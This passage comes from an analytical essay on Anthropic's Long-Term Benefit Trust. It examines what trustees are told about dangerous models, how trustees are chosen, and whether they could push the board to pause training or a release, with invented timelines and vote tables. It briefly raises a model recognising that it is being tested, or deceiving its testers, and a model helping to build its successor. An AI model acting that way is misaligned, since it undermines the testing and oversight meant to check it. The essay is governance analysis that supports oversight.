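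The regular briefings partly make up for this. They must cover model training, tests of capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses, so the trustees could hear about a problem months before a Risk Report. However, "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year. The policy also doesn't say who gives the briefings or whether trustees can question researchers without managers in the room.

Under the 2023 arrangement, the trustees can also request information from the company. The strength of this right depends on whether Anthropic must answer fully and quickly or management can refuse sensitive requests. Those terms are in a contract that Anthropic had not published when it described the right. Even if Anthropic must answer every request, the trustees may not know what to ask for.

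The trustees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of safety goals. Every full-time employee gets it too, and the public can read a redacted version. It helps the trustees see whether safety projects are running late, but it isn't meant to warn them about a particular model.

### Directors and staff

Class T directors can probably learn more than the trustees who elected them. Delaware law lets directors inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their job, and they can question executives at board meetings. Anthropic also gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible safety policy violations, including those that turned out to be unfounded. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. The policy does not require it to notify the Trust in either case.

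A director who learns something alarming may not be free to tell the trustees. Directors owe the company a duty to protect its confidential information, so one who forwarded unpublished test results could be taking a legal risk unless the board or an agreement allowed it. The trustees could reduce this problem by agreeing with the company in advance on what their directors may share.

Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The trustees are not on the list, so an employee who distrusted senior management would have no official way to reach them directly.

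The process is also for reporting breaches of the policy, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule, so an engineer who thinks the company is moving too fast might have nothing to report. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff must still protect trade secrets, but the promise makes it easier for them to tell the public, and therefore the trustees, that something is wrong.

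### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The company soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff.

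By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with other organizations. An evaluator watching a training run could discover a dangerous ability at almost the same time as Anthropic's own researchers. Of the outside sources in the table, these evaluators offer the trustees the earliest information.

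It is unclear whether the evaluators must report to the Trust, the board or management. In September, Anthropic wrote that no standards existed for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, so the trustees can read them when the public does, but perhaps after the important decision has been made. The safety policy, which took effect in July before the program began, does not mention embedded evaluators and gives the trustees no right to hear from them privately.

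Funding complicates the evaluators' independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it would still have a reason to avoid upsetting it. A private way to reach the trustees would help, because an evaluator could raise a concern without accusing the client in public or relying on management to pass it on.

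Amodei has since included embedded evaluators among five principles for a proposed AI law. Legislation could settle who receives the evaluators' findings. Until then, the trustees' best option may be to request an outside review of a Risk Report and urge the company to propose METR as the reviewer, since METR's team would already know the company's systems. This power applies only to Risk Reports, so the trustees can't use it to order a review of an unfinished model.

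### The trustees' time and resources

Even complete information is of little use to trustees who don't have time to study it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust had four trustees and a vacancy on October 21. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard professor who also advises the US government on defense and technology, and Ben Bernanke is the former chair of the Federal Reserve. At least three of the four have other substantial jobs and could hardly follow a training run day by day.

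Kahn writes that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks. If the leaders ask for advice early, the trustees could get more warning than any formal report would give them, but the leaders choose when to ask.

Trustees without much time could still do the job well if they had a small staff to read test results, prepare questions and follow up on the answers. Neither Anthropic's 2023 statement introducing the Trust nor its safety policy states whether they have one, what their pay, working hours and budget are, or whether they may hire their own experts at the company's expense. Anthropic has said that trustees have no financial stake in the company, which rules out shares but not a fee. These terms might be in the Trust Agreement, which was still secret in late October.

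To verify the safety of an unreleased model, the trustees' expert would need permission to use it, and probably also enough computing power to run serious tests and help from the engineers who built it. Anthropic controls all of these, so a budget alone would not be enough. If the trustees have no right to bring in their own expert, the closest they can get is approving the reviewer of a Risk Report.

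### A dangerous ability on day 1

Suppose Anthropic published its latest Risk Report yesterday. Today, on day 1, a test shows that a half-trained model can do AI research without human help, and training continues. In the table below, the dates of the company's actions are invented, but the deadlines follow the safety policy.

| Day | What happens | What the policy requires Anthropic to tell the trustees |
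|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test reveals the ability | Nothing before the next briefing, which has no fixed date |
| 30 | Training ends and staff start using the model | Nothing before the next briefing |
| 45 | Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly | Nothing before the next briefing, but it now has 30 days to publish an analysis |
| 75 | Anthropic publishes the analysis on the last permitted day | Nothing privately, though the trustees can read the published analysis |
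| 90 | Anthropic releases the model to customers | Nothing more, if the earlier analysis is still adequate |
| About 180 | The next Risk Report is due | The report, the decision and the internal feedback, once management has approved the report |

Unless someone briefs them earlier, the trustees might first hear of the ability on day 75, more than ten weeks after the test and 45 days after staff began using the model. The charter doesn't help them learn of it sooner, because Anthropic hasn't transferred the model to anyone.

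The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination, so a slower decision means a later deadline. If the company took until day 85 to decide, the trustees might learn of the ability only on day 90, from the analysis Anthropic would have to publish with the release.

For internal models, the 30-day rule covers only misalignment and automated research. If a model had learned to design biological weapons, Anthropic could use it internally for months without having to publish an analysis, and the trustees would depend on the briefings or on somebody deciding to tell them.

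In practice the trustees might hear much sooner. Dario Amodei could call them on day 1, and if the company was candid, they would learn the result in a monthly briefing by about day 30. Anthropic has a good reason not to hide it, since many employees will eventually read the full Risk Report and some would notice if the trustees had been the last to know. But if Anthropic wanted to finish training first, it could probably wait several weeks to tell them without breaking a written rule.

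The trustees could ask management to alert them within two days of any test result above an agreed level of danger. If management refused, the board could order it to do so by an ordinary majority vote, without amending the charter. Somebody would still have to judge whether a result exceeded that level, so the order would work best if the embedded evaluators could alert the trustees too.

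## How trustees are chosen

Early warning of a dangerous model helps only if the trustees are willing to act on it. That depends partly on who chose them, who can replace them and what they would lose by defying the company.

### Appointment, terms and removal

Anthropic picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, a practice Morley and colleagues compare to that of many nonprofit hospital boards. Investors have no vote on who becomes a trustee. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee to keep the Trust under Delaware law, but it has no part in choosing directors.

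Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve more than one. The lawyers kept terms short so that trustees would often reassess one another, but short terms also make it easy to drop a colleague. If a majority of trustees decides elections, and three of the five think the other two are overreacting by wanting to use the Trust's votes to stop a training run, the three can decline to re-elect them. The two would then be gone within a year. A cautious majority could also remove more relaxed colleagues this way.

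Before they appoint a new trustee, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can appoint a candidate even if the directors or chief executive object.

The company's opinion probably counts for more than this suggests. Richard Fontaine had evidently spoken with both Dario and Daniela Amodei by the time he joined, because Anthropic quoted him then as saying that conversations with them and the Trust's team had made clear how seriously the company took AI's risks. A candidate the chief executive disliked might well withdraw, and trustees who rely on the company for information would have a reason not to insist on the appointment. If re-electing a trustee counts as an appointment, the chief executive can also comment on every trustee every year.

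In January, Anthropic (2026) wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Quartz (2026) reported that all trustees are selected independently of Anthropic's management and investors, which is fair for investors but too strong for management.

Neither Anthropic's lawyers nor its announcements describe a way to remove a trustee before their term ends. Delaware's Court of Chancery can ordinarily remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, and a large enough majority of stockholders might replace the trustees by amending the Trust Agreement. If a trustee has only become unpopular, the other trustees may have to wait for the term to end.

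Anthropic made the agreement public on October 26 by filing it as an exhibit with its listing documents, according to Rijo. Earlier that month, loops had suspected that it might contain further rules on choosing trustees. If its current terms differ from those the lawyers described in 2023, for example by letting the company refuse a candidate, the current terms apply.

### The trustees since 2023

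| Trustee | Main job when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | 2023 | April 2024 | To lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
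| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | – |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | – |
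| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | – |

None of the stated reasons for leaving involves a disagreement with Anthropic. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's leaders when leaving, though "end of term" doesn't show whether they wanted another term.

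The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left. It had only three for nearly two-thirds of the time between then and October 2026, including a stretch of about 14 months after Christiano left. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. The other opened when Cuéllar left in August, according to Kahn, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a replacement.

An empty seat can affect what the Trust is able to do. If trustees decide by majority, two people can control a Trust of three. A Trust of four can split evenly, so trustees who disagreed about a pause might be unable to replace a director or choose a fifth trustee to break the tie.

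### What independence requires

A trustee is independent if they can vote against Anthropic's wishes without suffering for it and do not owe the company their seat. This requires that they hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it for their career or selection.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee on January 21, 2026, and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. No other trustee has gone directly from the Trust to a job at the company.

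#### No equity

Trustees hold no shares, and Quartz reports that they are paid only for their time and service. A fee gives them much less incentive than stock would to oppose delaying a model, because it does not shrink when a delay hurts the share price.

Nothing suggests that Cuéllar broke this rule, but it covers only a trustee's time in office. Technology companies commonly pay senior executives partly in stock, so a trustee who expected to join management in August would already have had a reason in June to care about Anthropic's value, which had reached $965 billion in a funding round in May. The ban on equity therefore works best for trustees who have no prospect of a job at the company.

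#### No career dependence

When Cuéllar became a trustee, he seemed unlikely to need a job at Anthropic. He was running the Carnegie Endowment and chairing the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-maker, and he had arranged to lead a research center and a scholarship program at Stanford from July. A trustee with that many alternatives can risk annoying a company, but he joined Anthropic only weeks after the date he had set for returning to Stanford.

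How much harm the overlap did depends on when he and Anthropic began to discuss the job, which Kahn's report does not cover. If they started after he had stopped taking part in the Trust's decisions, it did little. If they started in the spring, he might have been a candidate for a senior post while the Trust was choosing its fourth director and gaining its powers over outside reviewers. There is no sign that he favored the company in either matter. But the remaining trustees have now seen that a seat on the Trust can lead to an executive job, and any who want one have a reason to stay on good terms with management.

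Other fields handle this problem with a waiting period. An American audit firm, for example, generally cannot audit a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for trustees would have stopped Cuéllar from moving directly to Anthropic. But Anthropic would lose the chance to hire people who understand its mission unusually well, and some good candidates might refuse to become trustees. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for a body whose main qualification is its independence.

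Stubbs has a weaker connection to the company. Less than three weeks before he joined the Trust, Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an adviser on generative AI to its largest faculty. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped the faculty get access to leading models, including Claude, and that he remains on its AI committee. Anthropic was a supplier to his employer, and he doesn't owe his career to it. He should probably still stay out of any Harvard decision about buying from Anthropic.

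#### No reliance on the company for selection

The four existing trustees elected Cuéllar. Three of them, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, were among Anthropic's original choices, and the fourth, Fontaine, had joined when those three were the only trustees. Anthropic's choices therefore influenced later appointments too, though this influence should fade over time. Shah is now the only trustee whom Anthropic picked directly.

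Cuéllar's move complicates this too, because he was one of the three trustees in office when the Trust appointed Bernanke on July 9. A future executive of the company therefore probably had a say in choosing one of the people who now oversee it. The result is reassuring in this case, because Bernanke is a Nobel laureate in economics who ran the Federal Reserve for eight years and has little need of a technology company's favor.

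### Too little expertise in AI safety?

Christiano helped develop the standard technique for training chatbots on human feedback, and Matheny had worked on risks from AI for years. The Trust has not replaced either of them with someone from the same field. It has appointed a national security expert, a judge, an economist and a physicist. Robinson, who has also left, was not a safety researcher, but he went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that has long made AI risk a priority.

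This record supports Mowshowitz's criticism that the Trust is not an AI safety body. The criticism is stronger because Anthropic itself wrote, on the cover of its listing documents, that it intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover national security, public policy and social enterprise, but no trustee has made a career in AI safety.

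A lack of technical background among trustees matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it probably would be in any serious dispute about a pause. Such trustees may not think to ask whether a model recognized that it was being tested, or may accept a confident answer from the model's engineers. Trustees also have to approve outside reviewers, and without knowing the field it is hard to tell a rigorous evaluator from one who only has a good reputation. Their choice of directors could make the problem worse, since trustees and directors who lack the same knowledge will not correct each other.

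Shah defended Cuéllar's appointment by saying that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this. Anthropic has similarly argued that AI will change global health, international security and democratic institutions as well as technology and business.

This defense is strengthened by the fact that many of the trustees' decisions are not about how models work. If management wants to release a dangerous model on the grounds that a Chinese rival will soon offer the same abilities, Fontaine, who has served at the National Security Council and the State Department, may judge that claim better than a machine-learning researcher would. Anthropic introduced Bernanke as the central banker who steered the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis. That job required him to make expensive decisions on incomplete evidence, as a decision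 to pause would.

Stubbs comes closest to filling the technical gap. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence even against prevailing opinion. He has also written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can answer the same question differently each time. Someone with that training should be able to spot a badly designed test, even without knowing all the ways an AI system might deceive its testers.

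Trustees from outside AI safety can still take the risks of AI seriously. Bernanke publicly recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it.

Anthropic's supporters could add that independent safety experts are hard to find. The field is small, and many of its leading people work for AI companies, advise governments or run organizations that evaluate the companies' models. Matheny and Christiano both left the trust because of other work. A candidate would need to know the field well, hold no stock in Anthropic and be willing to give up jobs that conflict with the role.

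These are good reasons for having a mixed group of trustees, but not for having no safety specialist. One seat is empty, so the trustees could add someone with Christiano's expertise without losing Fontaine's. They could look for someone to do the job full-time, which would reduce the conflicts of interest that led the first two specialists to leave and give the Trust a member with time to question researchers. A search might reasonably take months, but the Trust has been without a specialist since April 2024.

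### What happens when trustees choose their successors

The trustees elect their own successors, which keeps investors from filling the Trust with their allies. If investors could choose even two of the five trustees, they could control four seats on Anthropic's board by persuading only one other trustee.

The disadvantage is that the group can change gradually without any outsider's agreement. People tend to appoint those they know and respect. Each of the Trust's appointments since 2023 is easy to defend, but together they have taken it from two specialists in AI risk to none. The opposite could also happen. Trustees who thought all AI development was reckless could fill every vacancy with people who agreed, until after a few years no trustee held a different view.

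The only outsiders who can correct Anthropic's trustees are the company and its stockholders. They would generally lose money from a pause, so they have much more reason to act if the trustees become too cautious than if the trustees become too relaxed. By contrast, a hospital board that picks its own members usually still answers to a state attorney general, who can step in if the board neglects the hospital's charitable purpose.

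Fortune quotes Fried, the critic of special guardians, as arguing that the directors of OpenAI's foundation are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Anthropic's trustees are more constrained than those directors, but mostly by people with a financial stake.

The trustees could correct some of this themselves by publishing the qualifications they are looking for, or by asking a scientific academy to suggest candidates for the empty seat. They would still have to consult Anthropic before appointing anyone, but they could draw up their own shortlist first.

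## Whether the trustees could force a pause

However well the trustees choose their colleagues, they cannot run Anthropic. According to Popular AI, the company wrote in its listing documents that the Trust has no authority to manage it day to day or set its strategy. Stopping a training run is a management decision, and slowing all training is a strategic one. Trustees who want either against the wishes of Dario Amodei and the other executives therefore have to get it from the board. The argument that they could do so has six premises:

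1. The trustees learn of the danger while there is still time to act.
2. Enough of them agree that Anthropic should stop.
3. They win over a majority of the directors, or install one.
4. Those directors vote for the pause.
5. Executives and staff carry it out.
6. Nobody reverses it before it has served its purpose.

If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be about 26% (0.8⁶). The 80% figure is invented, but it shows how a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. In practice the premises tend to hold or fail together. A test result frightening enough to unite the trustees would probably also alarm directors and engineers, so the trustees have a much better chance of forcing a pause in an obvious emergency than in a dispute over ambiguous evidence.

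### Learning of the danger and agreeing to act

Whether the trustees learn in time depends on what they want to stop. In the earlier example of a model that can do AI research without human help, the test is on day 1, staff start using the model on day 30, and it goes on sale on day 90. Trustees who are briefed on the result on day 30 are too late to stop the training run but have 60 days to stop the release, or 15 days if they first hear of it on day 75.

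The trustees then have to agree. There were four in late October, so they could split evenly. Kevin Frazier, the director of the Texas program on AI and law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

Even trustees of excellent character might all be alarmed by a test result but disagree about the remedy. One might want to stop all training, and another might want only to hold back the release. A third might be satisfied with an outside review, while the fourth thinks a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. They would probably settle on the mildest remedy most of them could accept, which might not include a pause.

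The trustees would also have to consider the effects of a false alarm. If they forced a pause and the alarming result turned out to come from a badly designed test, directors and staff would be less likely to believe them the next time. This is a good reason to check the evidence first, but training would continue while they did.

### Advice and refusal

The trustees' mildest option is to tell management privately what they think. Anthropic says the Trust's job includes advising the board and the company's leaders. Private advice takes very little time and can change a decision before anyone has had to defend it in public. It works only on people open to persuasion, but Amodei may well be one of them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's listing documents understate its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, advice is more likely to work than the documents suggest.

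According to an unconfirmed claim in the press, the trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If this is true, the trustees, whom critics have called powerless, have some influence over releases. It would not show that they can sway an unwilling company, because management may already have favored a limited release. The evidence would be stronger if management had planned a wide release and narrowed it after hearing the trustees' objections.

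Advice carries more weight if the trustees are prepared to repeat it in public. They can already do so in their commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). A trustee could also resign and explain why. If Ben Bernanke announced that he was leaving because Anthropic had ignored a serious danger, investors and regulators would quickly want to know more. But a trustee can resign only once, and the Trust would lose a vote for caution. Confidentiality rules might also prevent the trustee from describing the evidence, which would make the warning easier to dismiss.

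The trustees can also refuse their consent where Anthropic needs it. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German, Theo Francis writes that the Trust has the authority to block important decisions. Anthropic's safety policy, its September 2026 charter and Delaware law support this for four kinds of decision:

- accepting a Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead
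- choosing a particular outside reviewer for a Risk Report
- converting the Class T share into ordinary stock
- amending the charter in a way that damages the special rights of the Class T share

A wider veto would have to come from the Trust Agreement or another contract with the company. Morley and colleagues listed the trustees' powers in 2023 and did not include such a veto.

Two of the four vetoes protect the Trust, and a third concerns who checks the company's work. Only the veto over Risk Reports could delay a model. In the day-1 example, management could avoid that veto by arguing that its monitoring makes the model safe enough. Francis's description is accurate about attempts to weaken the Trust, but too broad if readers take "important decisions" to include ordinary decisions to train or release a model.

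### Pressing the directors

To go further, the trustees need the board. They would probably start with its safety and risk committee. KSL reports that the committee's members in late October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold Class T seats. Reed Hastings, the third Class T director at the time, was the lead independent director. These three were well placed to question executives and ask for test results.

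Directors who wanted a pause would also need to get it onto the board's agenda. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and might be slow to schedule the vote, though company bylaws usually let a certain number of directors call a special meeting. The directors could not pass a written resolution instead of meeting, because Delaware law requires every director to consent to one.

The directors may listen to the trustees and still refuse a pause. They owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, so a director who thinks the monitoring is adequate ought to vote against one.

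The trustees cannot solve this problem by electing someone who promises to vote for a pause. A director who made that promise before seeing the evidence would give up the independent judgment the law requires, and management could use the promise to challenge the vote in court. The trustees may choose someone whose published views make a cautious vote likely, but that person might still side with management after reading the evidence.

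### The votes on a full board

In the day-1 example, suppose the trustees hear of the result on day 30 and want Anthropic to stop using the model internally and cancel the release. Suppose also that all seven board seats are filled and the three directors whom the trustees do not elect side with management. A pause then needs the votes of all four Class T directors. One of those four is the designated director, and the nominating committee can refer that director's removal or replacement to employees.

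The delays in the table below are guesses. The trustees take ten days to agree among themselves and lobby the directors. They have a replacement ready, who needs five days to study the evidence before voting. The nominating committee takes a week to object, and employees take four weeks to vote. The trustees win every employee vote. Votes for the pause come first in each count.

| Who objects among the Class T directors? | Count on the board | Do employees decide? | Board orders the pause |
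|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4–3 | No | Day 40 |
| A director who is not the designated one | 3–4, then 4–3 after a replacement | No | Day 46 |
| The designated director, with one employee vote on both removal and replacement | 3–4, then 4–3 | Yes, once | Day 81 |
| The designated director, with separate employee votes | 3–4, then 3–3 after the removal, then 4–3 | Yes, twice | Day 117 |

The second case is quick because the Trust is the only holder of Class T stock. Unless the charter forbids it, a sole stockholder can remove one director and elect another by signing a document, without calling a meeting.

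In the first three cases the board acts before the release on day 90. In the fourth, customers have had the model for 27 days, so the board has to withdraw a model that some of them have already built into their own products. Staff start using the model on day 30 in all four cases, so by the time the board acts they have used it for 10 days in the fastest case and 87 in the slowest. If the model can do AI research by itself, those 87 days may be the most dangerous part, since it could have helped to build its successor.

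The trustees also need a replacement ready. They had left Jay Kreps's seat empty for about five months by late October. If they took that long to find a replacement after the first vote, the second case would end around day 195 instead of day 46.

After losing the first vote in the third or fourth case, the trustees would need at least another 41 days, and management would know what they were trying to do. Management would still have a majority on the board for most of that time, so it could also use the delay to bring the release forward to day 60. A chief executive who sincerely believed the model was safe might see nothing wrong with that.

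If employees vote against removing the designated director, the trustees are left with three votes out of seven. They would need one more, and could still try to persuade one of the other three directors. In late October one of these was Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, who is neither a founder nor an executive of Anthropic. She would be hard to win over because her firm has an interest in the company's growth.

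### The same dispute with an empty seat

The board had only six members in late October because one of the Class T seats was vacant. With six members, the trustees' three directors cannot order a pause over management's objections, even if all three want one. Amodei can decide a three-to-three vote against them if the chief executive's power to break ties survived the listing, and otherwise the tied motion fails. The next table uses the same delays and assumes that the trustees have a candidate ready for each seat they need to fill.

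| Sitting Class T directors | Vacant seat | Count on day 40 | Do employees decide? | Board orders the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three favor a pause | Not the designated seat | 3–3 | No | Day 46 |
| All three favor a pause | The designated seat | 3–3 | Yes, once | Day 81 |
| Two favor it, and one who is not the designated director objects | Not the designated seat | 2–4 | No | Day 46 |
| Two favor it, and one objects | The designated seat | 2–4 | Yes, once | Day 81 |
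| Two favor it, and the designated director objects | Not the designated seat | 2–4 | Yes, twice if the votes are separate | Day 117 |

A vacancy leaves the trustees without a majority on day 40, but it can still be a smaller obstacle than a designated director who disagrees with them, because they can fill the seat without first removing anyone. If the vacant seat is not the designated one and the other three Class T directors agree, the trustees can go from a tie on day 40 to a majority on day 46, once the new director has studied the evidence.

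A vacancy is a much bigger problem if the trustees have nobody ready to fill it. They need one willing candidate for the first two cases and two for the others. Each would have to join a divided board during a serious dispute at a public company, with perhaps five days to study the evidence. Few people with the right experience would agree to that at a week's notice. The trustees could keep a short list of people who had already agreed to serve and whom lawyers had checked for conflicts of interest.

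### Carrying out the order

If the trustees get their four votes, the board can order Anthropic to stop, but somebody else has to switch off the computers and change the software permissions. Amodei might object to the decision and still carry it out, as executives often do when a board overrules them. The trustees would then have forced a pause without changing the company's leadership.

The order could also fail without open defiance. If it named a single model, engineers might switch the same computers to a slightly different one. If it banned internal use, there would probably be exceptions for safety research, which is hard to separate from other research when a model helps with both. The directors have no engineers of their own, so they would have to rely on embedded evaluators, or on the managers they had just overruled, to find out whether the pause was real. They could reduce these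 problems with a precise order that covers successor models and specifies who may approve exceptions.

If Amodei refused, the board's most severe option would be to dismiss him, which takes the same four votes as the pause. He would lose his job but keep his seat on the board, because the Trust cannot remove a director it did not elect. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC, unless its rules require him to work for Anthropic. The new chief executive would report to a board that still included Amodei and his sister.

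The four directors would have to find a new chief executive quickly. A successor from inside the company would know the technology but might be another founder or someone loyal to the founders. An outsider would need months to learn which employees to trust. Either would have to persuade thousands of employees to accept a pause that their former chief executive had opposed.

### What happened at OpenAI

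The closest real test came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It accused him of a lack of candor but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, signed it too. OpenAI had two interim chief executives within three days. Altman returned on the fourth day, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

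OpenAI's directors had a majority and used it. They lost control of the company because the staff would not accept the result. Employees had no vote on the board's membership, but the company was worth very little without them. Microsoft, which also had no vote, made their threat to leave believable by offering them jobs.

The directors made things worse by not explaining their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. The directors might have lost anyway, but they gave potential supporters no evidence to share with colleagues. If Anthropic's board ever orders a pause, it should be ready to show staff the test results the same day.

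The case is limited evidence about pauses. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. OpenAI's employees were defending a person, and nobody had asked them to delay a model. Staff who would revolt over an unexplained dismissal might accept a six-week delay if they could see why it was needed. Anthropic has also recruited many people who take catastrophic risks seriously, though they too own stock and might trust Amodei's judgment more than that of four part-time directors.

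The trustees have some advantages that OpenAI's board lacked. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so no separate body could replace them once they had agreed to resign. If Anthropic's four Class T directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could elect others, although employees might have a say in one of the choices. Protesters would therefore have to get the trustees to give in as well as the board. Anthropic also depends less on its investors' goodwill. By Mowshowitz's count it has about $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so investors could not threaten to leave it without money within a week.

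Other differences favor management. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote and can fill three board seats, while Altman had no special voting stock. Anthropic's employees may also have a formal vote on whether the trustees get their fourth director. In such a vote, a large group of employees could defeat the trustees without risking their jobs or signing a letter, whereas OpenAI's staff had to organize a revolt.

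An order to withhold one model's release would therefore serve the trustees better than dismissing Amodei. It would leave him in charge, give employees less reason to take sides, and let him change his mind without a public defeat. Dismissing him would turn a dispute about evidence into one about loyalty, roughly the kind OpenAI's board lost after it fired Sam Altman.

### Keeping the pause in force

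A four-to-three majority is lost if one director changes sides, as Sutskever did within days. If a Class T director did the same after a fall in the share price, the next vote would go four to three the other way, and the trustees would have to start replacing directors again.

Management's allies could also go to court. Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide whether a director was validly elected or removed, and it hears such cases quickly. While a case is pending, the court often orders the company to keep to its ordinary business and avoid major actions. Management would then argue that the training run was ordinary business, and the trustees would reply that the board had lawfully stopped it. If this dispute stayed unresolved for even a few weeks, the run could finish in the meantime.

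Stockholders might respond by trying to abolish the Trust, but if that still takes a supermajority, it would probably take too long to stop the trustees from blocking a particular release. Abolition is a greater threat to a long pause. The trustees' one-year terms are too, because a trustee who insisted on a two-year halt would need to be re-elected by colleagues at least once before it ended.

The trustees could most plausibly force a delay of several weeks to one model, after a test result that any careful director would find alarming. The later premises are all less likely to hold if the trustees want to halt frontier training altogether. Four experienced executives would have to vote against the company's main business plan, employees would have to accept a threat to their own jobs and savings, and everyone would have to resist pressure for much longer.

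### A power that nobody has used

The trustees may never have to win such a fight. If Amodei expected to lose, he might give way as soon as they raised their concerns, and outsiders would see only a delayed release. Other institutions have benefited from powers they did not use. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it would, on certain conditions, buy the bonds of governments in financial trouble. Their borrowing costs fell sharply, and the bank never bought any bonds under the program.

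Anthropic's trustees cannot pause development themselves. They need cooperative directors, a compliant workforce and perhaps a majority of voting employees, so management has reason to discount their threat. By contrast, investors believed the European Central Bank's announcement because the bank can create euros itself.

A small change in that discount can decide whether the threat works. Suppose management would lose 10 units of whatever it cares about if it delayed a model, and 40 if it resisted and was then defeated in public. It should give way if it thinks the trustees have more than a one-in-four chance of winning. If six premises each have an 80% chance of holding, the trustees' chance of winning is about 26%, which is just enough. At 75% each, their chance falls to about 18%, and management should resist.

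People who doubt the Trust's power can point to its record. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do something stockholders disliked. The trustees have not since shown this by forcing a pause, but they have had little opportunity to do so through the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, and they lost that majority less than seven weeks later. It is hard to conclude much from the trustees' inaction over so short a time.

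In July, Anthropic described the Trust as a body that works to hold the company to its mission. If the trustees had privately talked management out of a dangerous release, the public might never hear of it, so the absence of public reports doesn't show whether they have ever tried. Anthropic's executives know whether they have, and the executives' opinion of the trustees matters more to a future dispute than anyone else's.

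The trustees could give executives more reason to believe, without a confrontation, that the trust could replace a director in time to stop a release. They could demand an outside review of a Risk Report that management considers finished, and fill an empty board seat within weeks. By leaving Kreps's seat empty for months, they gave management a reason to doubt that they could act in time.

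## Whether the Trust could protect a pause

Suppose that in early 2027 Dario Amodei decides to stop training Anthropic's next model and withhold the one it has just finished. The board and the trustees agree, so the trustees don't need to persuade or replace anyone. A few months later, revenue has stalled, and people who never wanted the pause start looking for ways to end it.

The Trust's share lets the trustees vote for directors and do little else, so it helps mainly against people, such as investors, who need board seats to get their way. Engineers, lenders, customers and governments can make a pause painful without winning a vote.

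### Investors who want a different board

An activist fund would probably buy Class A shares, publish a letter about the money Anthropic was losing, and nominate its own candidates at the next annual meeting. It could compete for only three seats, and the founders' majority would defeat its candidates for all three. A hostile buyer would have the same problem.

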